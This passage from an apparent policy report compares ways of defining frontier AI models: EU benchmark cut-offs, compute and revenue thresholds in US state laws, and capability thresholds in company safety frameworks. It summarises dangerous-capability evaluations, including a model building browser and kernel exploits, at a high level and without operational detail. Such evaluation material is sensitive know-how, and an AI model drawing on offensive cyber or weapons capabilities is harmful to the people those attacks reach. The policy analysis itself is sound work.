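With GPT-4o as the reference, nine models count as having high-impact capabilities. With o1-preview as the reference, only o1-preview and o3-mini do, both from OpenAI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 no longer qualify, although their answers are the same in both cases.

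Hobbhahn and colleagues say the cut-off should separate the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest of the rest. They say the enforcement authority should choose it on legal, policy and risk grounds. By July 2025, they thought OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic cut-off than GPT-4o.

A regulator who can name the weakest of the most advanced models has already decided which models are the most advanced. The formula usefully applies that decision consistently to new models, but it doesn't justify the decision, and the precision of 0.99 can give the impression that it does. Glass made the same complaint about pass marks that examiners based on the median pupil.

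The regulator could justify the cut-off by finding out what the reference model can do, for instance whether it gives real help with a dangerous task. A cut-off justified this way would suit the law's purpose but fit poorly with Article 3(64), which ties the level to the most advanced models whether or not the danger has changed.

### Screening and updating

Running every benchmark on every model would waste money, so under the proposal evaluators would stop early when a model is clearly too weak. The proposal's percentages are illustrative.

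1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model below 65% does not have high-impact capabilities, and testing ends.
2. The provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%.
3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the total.

The first step removes 19 of the study's 33 models. The wording of the second step leaves some doubt about whether a model must miss both minimum scores to be removed or only one. Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9% on GPQA-diamond and 45.2% on MATH-level-5, and Claude 3 Opus missed only the mathematics minimum. If one miss is enough, 11 models reach the third step. Otherwise 13 do, but the same nine pass either way.

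The screen can contradict the formula, though. A model that equals o3-mini on three benchmarks but scores 64% on MMLU-Pro would total 2.69, well above the GPT-4o line and close to o1-preview, yet the screening rule would exclude it at the first step. A regulator might particularly want to look at a model like this, with narrower knowledge and excellent reasoning.

The proposal is to revise the benchmarks, the cut-off and the testing instructions every six months, with the cut-off fixed between revisions. Models that no longer reach the new cut-off would leave the class.

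Since early 2024, the median leader on Epoch's index has kept first place for about seven weeks, so three or four models could lead during the six months between revisions. More frequent revisions would follow the frontier more closely, but a company would have less warning of the cut-off that will apply when its model is ready. Each change of benchmark would also produce a new formula, and a score of 0.99 on the old formula could not be compared with scores on the new one.

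### Faults in the table

Hobbhahn and colleagues present their data as a proof of concept with "many known failures". The clearest is DeepSeek-R1's score of −2.66, which placed it 31st of 33. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek built it on the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which scored 1.83 and came fifth.

According to the paper, R1 kept running out of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, before it submitted an answer. Its score of 7.1% on GPQA-diamond is far below the 25% expected from guessing, which confirms that something went wrong.

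The screening steps would have made this mistake harder to spot. R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, so testing would have ended before anyone saw the even stranger results on the other benchmarks. An error in the test set-up would have looked like ordinary weakness and kept a strong model out of the class.

The authors suspect that there are other special cases. At least three rows look wrong:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
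|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.3% | 39.3% | 73.3% | 15.2% | −1.75 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 80.5% | −3.48 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −3.96 |

Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, appears to beat o1-preview at hard mathematics, by 73.3% to 73.0%. QwQ, another reasoning model, may have had the same trouble as R1. The two Llama models have the same GPQA-diamond score, which is far too high for models that do so badly on MMLU-Pro. These could be estimated scores, but the study doesn't mark which entries are estimates.

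These rows also affect other models, because the authors calculated the averages, spreads and weights from the whole table. Faulty zeros widen a benchmark's spread and so lower its coefficient. The coefficients are therefore unfit for actual use. The authors would presumably agree, since they say a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

### A stable order and an unstable line

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested whether the ranking holds when the data change. They compared the old and new rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair.

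| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points on every score | 0.966 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.913 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913 to 0.932 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799 to 0.883 |
| Ten models removed at random | 0.993 |
| Thirty models removed at random | 0.813 |

(For noise of 10 points the study prints two values, 0.7208 and 0.8182. Only 0.8182 is possible for 33 models without ties.)

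The authors conclude from results like these that the method is "sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", but they call the analysis preliminary in the annex that reports the tests.

The tests support the claim that the overall order is stable, though some of that stability is easy to explain. Removing models changes the weights but not the remaining models' answers, and a model that beats another on all four benchmarks will rank above it under any positive weights.

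A classification depends on much less than the whole ranking. Thirty-three models form 528 pairs, and tau gives each pair the same weight. The order of o3-mini and Llama 2 13B, which no reasonable amount of noise would reverse, counts as much as the order of GPT-4o and Mistral Large. If only GPT-4o and Mistral Large swapped places, tau would be 0.996, indicating an almost perfectly stable ranking, even though a company would have moved into or out of the regulated class.

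The benchmark-removal test can be redone with the line in mind. The next table drops one benchmark at a time, keeps the other published coefficients and uses GPT-4o's new total as the cut-off. (The authors recalculated their weights each time, so their totals would differ slightly.)

| Benchmark removed | The study's tau | Models at or above GPT-4o | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | |
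| MMLU-Pro | 0.913 | 11 | Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini enter |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.928 | 10 | Mistral Large enters |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.921 | 8 | Qwen2.5-72B leaves |
| HumanEval | 0.932 | 10 | Mistral Large enters |

Tau stays above 0.91 throughout, yet every removal changes who is in the class. Mistral Large qualifies in three of the four cases.

Noise has a similar effect. If each benchmark score carries independent random error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the smallest amount in the study, the error in a model's total has a standard deviation of

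0.025 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) = 0.13

That is two and a half times the gap between Mistral Large and the cut-off. If the cut-off were fixed at 0.993, Mistral Large would cross it in about 35% of repeated tests, and Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 1.11, would fall below it in about 19%. At least one model would change category in roughly half of the repeated tests.

So a stable rank order doesn't show that the classification is stable near the cut-off. But the doubt affects few models. Only four models other than GPT-4o lie within 0.26, or two standard deviations, of the cut-off: Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Amazon's Nova Pro. A regulator could retest those four, or examine them in more detail, and accept the formula's classification of the other 28. The proposal doesn't include such a margin, but it would be easy to add. The Commission's existing procedure already leaves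 room for one, since providers can submit further evidence and officials decide case by case.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A second comparison with a reference model applies once a model is in the systemic-risk class. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts wrote the code as a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security.

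That chapter allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks its provider already understands and has grounds to consider acceptable. The provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference on the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and know of no other difference between the models that would increase the risk. If these conditions hold, the provider can, for example, do without outside evaluators for that risk.

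The code requires the new model to score at or below the reference model on every relevant benchmark, whereas the formula in the Joint Research Centre's study lets a low score on one benchmark offset a high score on another. Mistral Large's total is lower than GPT-4o's, so it stays below the line in the study. If the study's four benchmarks were the relevant ones under the code, Mistral Large would fail the comparison with GPT-4o because it scores eight points higher in mathematics.

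The code's rule is better for judging safety. A model that is worse at chemistry but better at breaking into computers poses no less risk of cyber attacks, whatever its average score. But the rule depends on benchmarks that track the risk in question and on honest scores. A provider benefits from a low score here, as it does when contesting the systemic-risk label, whereas on a public leaderboard it benefits from a high one.

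## Why laws identify frontier developers by compute and revenue

The benchmark cut-off for the EU AI Act is still a proposal. Legislators in the EU and the United States have instead set their thresholds mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The American laws then assign the heaviest duties based on the developer's revenue.

### Counting operations

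The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion of these operations per second. At that rate, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A developer would need 53,000 such chips running at full speed for a week to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, and 530,000 to reach the American threshold of 10^26.

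Real training runs use only part of their chips' peak speed. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the peak for the newer H100 at 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and assumes that developers achieve 20% to 60% of it. At 40%, about 29,000 H100s would take 100 days to reach 10^26 operations.

Heim and Koessler give several reasons why this number suits a regulator:

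- A company can work it out before training starts, from the size of the model and the amount of data. It has to do so anyway, because it must reserve and pay for the chips. The law can therefore impose duties during training, such as protecting the model from theft.
- The firms that rent out computing power can confirm how much a developer used without seeing the model or its data.
- It tracks cost. They estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs $7 million and a run of 10^26 costs $70 million, at a rental price they call rather optimistic. Universities and small start-ups mostly fall below the line.
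- It is hard to reduce without harming the product. A company that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, but it might lower its score on a particular benchmark and lose very little capability.

The last reason is a serious reason to prefer compute to the benchmark cut-offs in the previous section. A benchmark score also comes too late for a rule about training, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

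The weakness of using compute is that it is only indirectly linked to risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. Suppose each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

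Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter. A company whose model crossed the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine most of the safeguards. They compare this approach with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create.

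### The American line

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023 as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote a fuller definition. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the order was issued, according to Maldonado's August 2026 comparison of the definitions, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

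California's legislators used the same figure in 2024 in the bill SB 1047, and at first they added a benchmark test. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the version that the state Senate passed in May also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This was a frozen reference-model cut-off, like Cedar's original 71% in the toy example. It would have kept covering capable models as developers learned to train them with less compute.

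Critics said the bill would stifle innovation. Legislators removed the benchmark test and added a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. Both changes narrowed the bill, since models below the compute threshold could no longer be covered because of their benchmark results, and models above it were exempt if their training compute cost $100 million or less. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway.

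California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. It regulates companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the compute threshold, as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, so a company can be a frontier developer before its model is finished. The strictest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which Maldonado defines as those with revenue of $500 million or more.

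| Law or draft | Compute line | Revenue line for the strictest duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, which the provider can contest | none | in force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million | in effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | $500 million | signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million | a statute by August 2026 |
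| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | $500 million | a bipartisan draft in the US House in August 2026 |

The statuses of the last two come from Maldonado, who counts three states with such statutes and reports that both texts match California's language. The New York dates come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 originally had a $100 million floor for compute costs in its definition and also covered distilled models, which developers make by training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that most of the changes aligned the law with California's. The law firm Davis Polk describes the same two tiers, in which large frontier developers must publish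 and follow risk frameworks.

Four invented companies show how the two kinds of line combine.

| Company | Largest training run | Annual revenue | Annual spending on AI research | Under the EU Act | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $8 billion | presumed systemic risk | large frontier developer |
| Beech | 3 × 10^26 | $50 million | $2 billion | presumed systemic risk | frontier developer, lighter duties |
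| Hazel | 4 × 10^25 | $30 billion | $300 million | presumed systemic risk | not covered |
| Maple | 8 × 10^24 | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | no presumption | not covered |

Alder and Beech used the same amount of compute, so a regulator looking only at compute would expect similar risks from both. Beech has lighter duties because it earns less, which spares a young company some expense. But revenue is evidence of what a company can afford, and only weak evidence of what its model can do. Maple is below both laws' compute thresholds even if its model is the best of the four.

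### How many models are above the lines

A fixed compute threshold identifies the frontier only while few developers can reach it. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run grows tenfold in about 17 months, so a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be only a hundredth of that size in less than three years. Epoch AI's definition of a frontier model avoids this problem because it covers models that were among the top five by training compute when they came out.

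By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, including three that generate video. It thought another 22 were probably below that threshold but couldn't be sure. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

The projections rise quickly from there. The next table counts "notable" models above 10^26, such as those that set records or attract many users, and leaves out variants of the same base model.

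| Start of year | Low scenario | Median | High scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, only about 11 of the models released in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest training run. Most models above the threshold would therefore be well behind the leaders. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

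These forecasts assume that the largest runs keep growing. At fivefold annual growth from Grok-3, released in February 2025, the largest run would have reached about 4.6 × 10^27 operations by July 2026. The largest that Epoch AI knew of that month was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Developers publish less than they used to, so there may be larger runs that outsiders haven't identified. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports heavy investment in getting more out of each operation, and notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models. The low scenario for 2027 looks more plausible now than when Epoch published it.

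Compute is not always easy to check. A regulator can ask the developer or its cloud provider for records, but outsiders often have to guess. When a developer releases too few details, Epoch AI estimates the compute of some models from their benchmark scores. On models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Epoch AI estimated that Qwen-2.5 72B had used 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold, when the actual figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

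### Five to fifteen providers

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice. They say they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations. They think the 10^25 threshold might have been appropriate when the Act passed, but warn that it could soon cover hundreds of models.

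One company can release many models, so hundreds of models may come from far fewer providers. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers, including Saudi Aramco, Huawei and Inflection as well as the familiar laboratories. So in mid-2025, the EU threshold still captured roughly the number of companies that the chairs expected, although the list includes companies they did not have in mind, and some developers on it may not sell their models in Europe. The chairs' assumption will fail if new companies cross the threshold, which becomes easier as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a study which found that the computing power per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled every 2.1 years. On that trend, a $70 million training run would cost less than $9 million a little over six years later.

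The chairs asked the European Commission to use its existing powers. It could raise the threshold, give providers a fast way to contest the label, add thresholds based on capability, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most capable models.

For more than a year, the Commission has discussed changing the compute threshold. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans to update it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year. But on 9 April 2026, four months before the rules for these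 models were due to become enforceable, the Commission had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold was still 10^25 when Maldonado compared the laws in August.

### Catching ordinary models and missing capable ones

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers models that are no longer unusual. Their developers have to pay for audits, risk frameworks and reports, and regulators with few technical staff have to read them. Maldonado calls this a "compliance tax" and thinks that covering these models also blurs the difference between frontier models and the many other capable ones.

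A compute threshold also misses capable models that took less compute to train, partly because algorithms improve. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. If a model needs 10^26 operations today, the slower rate means a developer could match it in two years with 3.1 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold. At the faster rate, it would take 3.6 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold too.

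DeepSeek V4 Pro outscores Grok 4 on Epoch's index, but its estimated compute is a fiftieth of Grok 4's, or roughly 10^25 operations. The American laws would therefore cover Grok 4 but not the stronger model.

A developer can also stay below the compute threshold by distilling a large model into a small one, which can then do much of what the large model can without repeating its training run. Maldonado also mentions pruning, which removes parts of a model, and quantization, which stores its numbers less precisely. Since New York dropped its provision on distilled models, a distilled model counts as a frontier model under these definitions only if its own training exceeds the threshold.

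Developers can also use more compute after training, when the model answers a question. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in September 2024, did better when it had more time to answer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that the small o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding within months. They think it unlikely that training o3-mini took more than 10^26 operations. A developer could also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and a threshold applied to each model's training compute would not account for this.

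Even the count of operations depends on what it includes. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the first stage of training, 1.5 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning, and 1 × 10^25 to generate synthetic training data. The first stage alone is below 10^26, but the total is 1.05 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler would count only the first stage, because measuring every later adjustment is impractical and, when they wrote, later stages were usually small. The EU Act's preamble counts all three. Ball and Ramakrishnan add harder cases, such as failed runs and models that keep learning after release, and worry that states with identical thresholds will answer these questions differently.

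A company near the threshold has a reason to choose the answer that favours it. Toner and Fist, summarizing a series of expert workshops on regulating frontier AI, compare this to how some customers of American banks split large payments into smaller ones because banks must report transactions above $10,000.

Regulators have reason to raise a compute threshold as computing gets cheaper, because more small companies will cross it, but also reason to lower it as algorithms improve, because models below it can do more than before. Toner and Fist attribute the difficulty of deciding which way to move the threshold to two meanings of "frontier AI", which can refer to the models that push the limits of what AI can do or to any model above a certain level of risk. The French and German proposal to raise the threshold suits the first meaning better than the second, because a dangerous model is still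 dangerous after more capable ones appear.

### A definition that an agency updates

Maldonado wants to replace the compute figure in American law with a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address. Congress would direct CAISI, the government centre that tested GLM-5.2, to write the definition, consult companies and update it regularly. This would deal with V4 Pro and distilled models, because it wouldn't matter how a developer reached a given capability. It would also give the states a common standard before their definitions diverge.

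Her proposal aims for a definition that follows dangerous capabilities and covers relatively few models. These aims could conflict. If twenty companies could build models that help someone make a biological weapon, an agency would have to give up one of the two.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise three objections to making dangerous capabilities the trigger for regulation. Experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and one purpose of regulation is to find out. Such properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. And a company would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities in its model if the law applied only once someone found one.

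The third objection is the strongest, but it is weaker against a definition based on general benchmarks, which companies run anyway to sell their models, or on tests that the agency conducts itself. Neither option solves the timing problem, because a company that needs to know its duties before training can estimate its compute much more reliably than its model's capabilities. This favours keeping a compute threshold as an early warning and adding capability as a second way for the law to apply, much as SB 1047's first draft did.

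An agency can revise a rule faster than Congress can amend a statute, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives this as a reason to combine a broad definition in the statute with a detailed one from an agency. But the paper warns that recent American case law makes rapid updating harder. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and they expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great economic or political importance, so Congress would have to spell out CAISI's power to change the definition.

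### Rules for companies that spend enough

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulatory triggers on the company rather than the model. Their illustrative rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, and they expect that group to change more slowly than the models do.

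Of the four invented companies, this rule would cover Alder, Beech and Maple. It would cover Beech fully despite its low revenue, and Maple despite the small amount of compute used to train its model. It would leave out Hazel, a rich company with a modest AI programme. On these figures, spending seems a better guide than revenue to which companies are trying to build the most capable models.

The approach would also cover dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal its training methods, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or use a powerful model internally without releasing it. Regulators could require such a company to report regularly on new capabilities and its precautions, without anyone having to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

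A company could try to escape regulation by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few firms. *California SB 53* (2025) also defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another.

The harder objection is that a dangerous model might come from a company that spends too little to be covered. If models well behind the leaders became able to help with biological weapons, a spending rule would not cover many of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They think the largest developers would still need special rules, because the newest systems would bring new kinds of risk, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest. They discuss strict controls on who may possess powerful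 models, which they fear would threaten personal liberty, and favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

They also describe a compromise in which training one model above a compute line brings the whole company under regulation. SB 53 partly works this way, because a compute line determines who is a frontier developer and the company's revenue determines how much the law requires of it. The compromise lets regulators examine a company's security and management, but it still excludes Maple.

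## Fixed capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

Laws that single out developers by compute and revenue largely let those developers decide which abilities make a model dangerous. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

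The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, each of which describes a harmful ability. A model that has the ability needs certain safeguards, an arrangement Anthropic calls an if-then commitment. The thresholds are criterion-referenced in Glaser's sense, so a model that can show a beginner how to make a biological weapon meets the threshold however it ranks against other models.

### From a feared harm to a safeguard

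The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on its members' practices, describes most of the steps. For biological weapons, they run roughly like this:

1. Specialists work out how an attack might happen and what usually stops people from carrying one out.
2. The company describes the ability that would remove the obstacle, such as giving a beginner significant help in making a known pathogen. This description is the threshold.
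3. Its staff choose tests that stand for the ability. If beginners fail mainly at laboratory work, a test might ask the model to find the mistake in a failed experiment.
4. They may set a passing score.
5. They test the model and try to bring out its best performance, an effort called elicitation.
6. People at the company weigh the results and decide whether the model has the ability.
7. If it does, or if they can't be sure that it doesn't, the safeguards apply.

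Steps 4 and 5 produce numbers, and the rest depends on judgement.

The tests in step 3 vary widely in how much work they take. The easiest approach is to compare the new model with an older one that the company has already assessed. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5 to be below its threshold for automated AI research because the model scored lower than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This comparison supports placing Sonnet 5 below the fixed threshold if Mythos 5 is itself below it and the tests cover the ability in question.

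A "bottleneck" assessment instead tests for a skill that attackers usually lack. The most expensive approach is a threat simulation, in which beginners act out a large part of an attack in harmless form. Only some of them have the model's help, and the testers measure how much more often that group succeeds.

### What the thresholds describe

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company then does |
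|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | Give beginners meaningful help in creating known severe threats | Withholds release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber security) | Attack many well-protected systems on its own | Applies safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keeps up its "ASL-3" protections, such as filters on answers and security against theft |
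| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon | Extends protections at least that strong to more uses of the model |

The OpenAI rows draw on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and its documents about GPT-6 Astra. The Anthropic rows draw on version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and it sets alert thresholds on its tests that are meant to warn the company before a model reaches one of these levels.

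None of the four descriptions in the table includes a test score. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cyber security. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

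- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks against hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) set out the evidence. Part of it came from Irregular, an outside security company.

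| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function, with four tries each | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 pieces of software, nearly all through zero-days | 10 | 1 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, 226 challenges | 86 | 34 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete ten long attacks, counting any success | 9 | 6 |

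OpenAI gives no passing score for any of these tests. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level, so the table shows that Astra is far better than one model below the Critical threshold, but not where that threshold is. If Astra had solved 60 of Irregular's 226 challenges instead of 86, a reader couldn't use the definition to determine whether the verdict should change.

The more direct evidence came from tests that OpenAI's own security experts supervised. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, along with standard tools and a goal. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another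 12 hours. It gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

These results match the wording of the threshold much more closely than a benchmark score does, because Astra did what the threshold describes. Someone still had to decide whether a browser, a kernel, and the flaws Irregular reported in phones and cloud databases amount to "many" systems. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. Irregular tested without internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the harness (the software around the model during a test), and some may come from what counts as "fully" hardened.

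OpenAI's conclusion seems reasonable and is the cautious reading of mixed evidence. But a company that wanted to avoid the label could have cited Irregular's result and argued that Astra fell short of the first condition.

### Ruling an ability out and showing that it is there

OpenAI tightened its controls before it reached this conclusion. On 7 August, 25 days before the positive finding, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring Astra wherever the model acted as an agent.

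Anthropic used the same reasoning with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers trials of how much the model helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it, and tests of its virology knowledge. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 crossed its threshold, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards.

Ruling out an ability requires a different test from showing that it is present. To rule one out, testers check a skill that the harmful task requires. If an attacker needs help with laboratory work, a model that is very bad at it can't supply that help, however much biology it knows. Passing such a test proves little, because the attack may require other skills. To show that an ability is present, testers need the model to perform the harmful task or something very close to it, as Astra did with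 the browser. Failing to do so is only weak evidence that the ability is absent, since a better prompt or another week of work might have led to success. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do.

A saturated test is of little use for either purpose. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability, and can give the model an easy test or a hard one.

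| | Easy, saturated test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if the model has the ability | 99% | 80% |
| Chance of passing if it doesn't | 95% | 5% |
| Company's estimate after a pass | 31% | 87% |
| Company's estimate after a failure | 8% | 8% |

A pass on the easy test raises the estimate from 30% to 31%. A failure would be informative, but on these numbers the chance of one is less than 4%. From a pass, the company learns that the model can do the test's tasks, which it could have guessed, and almost nothing about the ability those tasks are meant to represent.

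OpenAI retired the two tests it had used to assess the High level in cybersecurity because recent models had saturated them. ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, may soon be retired too. Astra scored 100% on it, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects contamination, meaning that test tasks or their answers were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from 2024 and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a new version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two zero-days.

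### Claude Opus 5.5, between two thresholds

Anthropic found in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had reached the same result for Claude Opus 5 in July, when it said it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities. Treating a model this way is a decision about safeguards, which a company can make without proving that the model would help a beginner build a weapon.

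CB-2 is much harder to test. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists, from designing a novel weapon through to deploying it. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top programmes, the specialists might number in the hundreds, and the weapon could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

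A responsible company can't run that test, but it can give a model pieces of the work, such as designing a genetic sequence with a harmless purpose, and ask experts whether the results resemble what a leading specialist would produce. It is a matter of opinion how much of a specialist's job those pieces make up. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

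According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's description of the CB-2 threshold focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" before May 2026. The new version requires the model to substitute for a specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that makes an expert team much more effective without replacing its scarcest member could plausibly meet the old description and fail the new one. Anthropic's own account of Mythos 5 comes close to describing such a model.

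These thresholds are fixed only until the company rewrites them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting its framework too, now that models are reaching levels it mostly defined in 2023. A company has good reasons to revise a description written before anybody had seen such a model, but this is also when it has the most to gain from a lenient revision. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. They note that outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from backsliding unless companies publish and justify each change.

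### How examiners set a passing score

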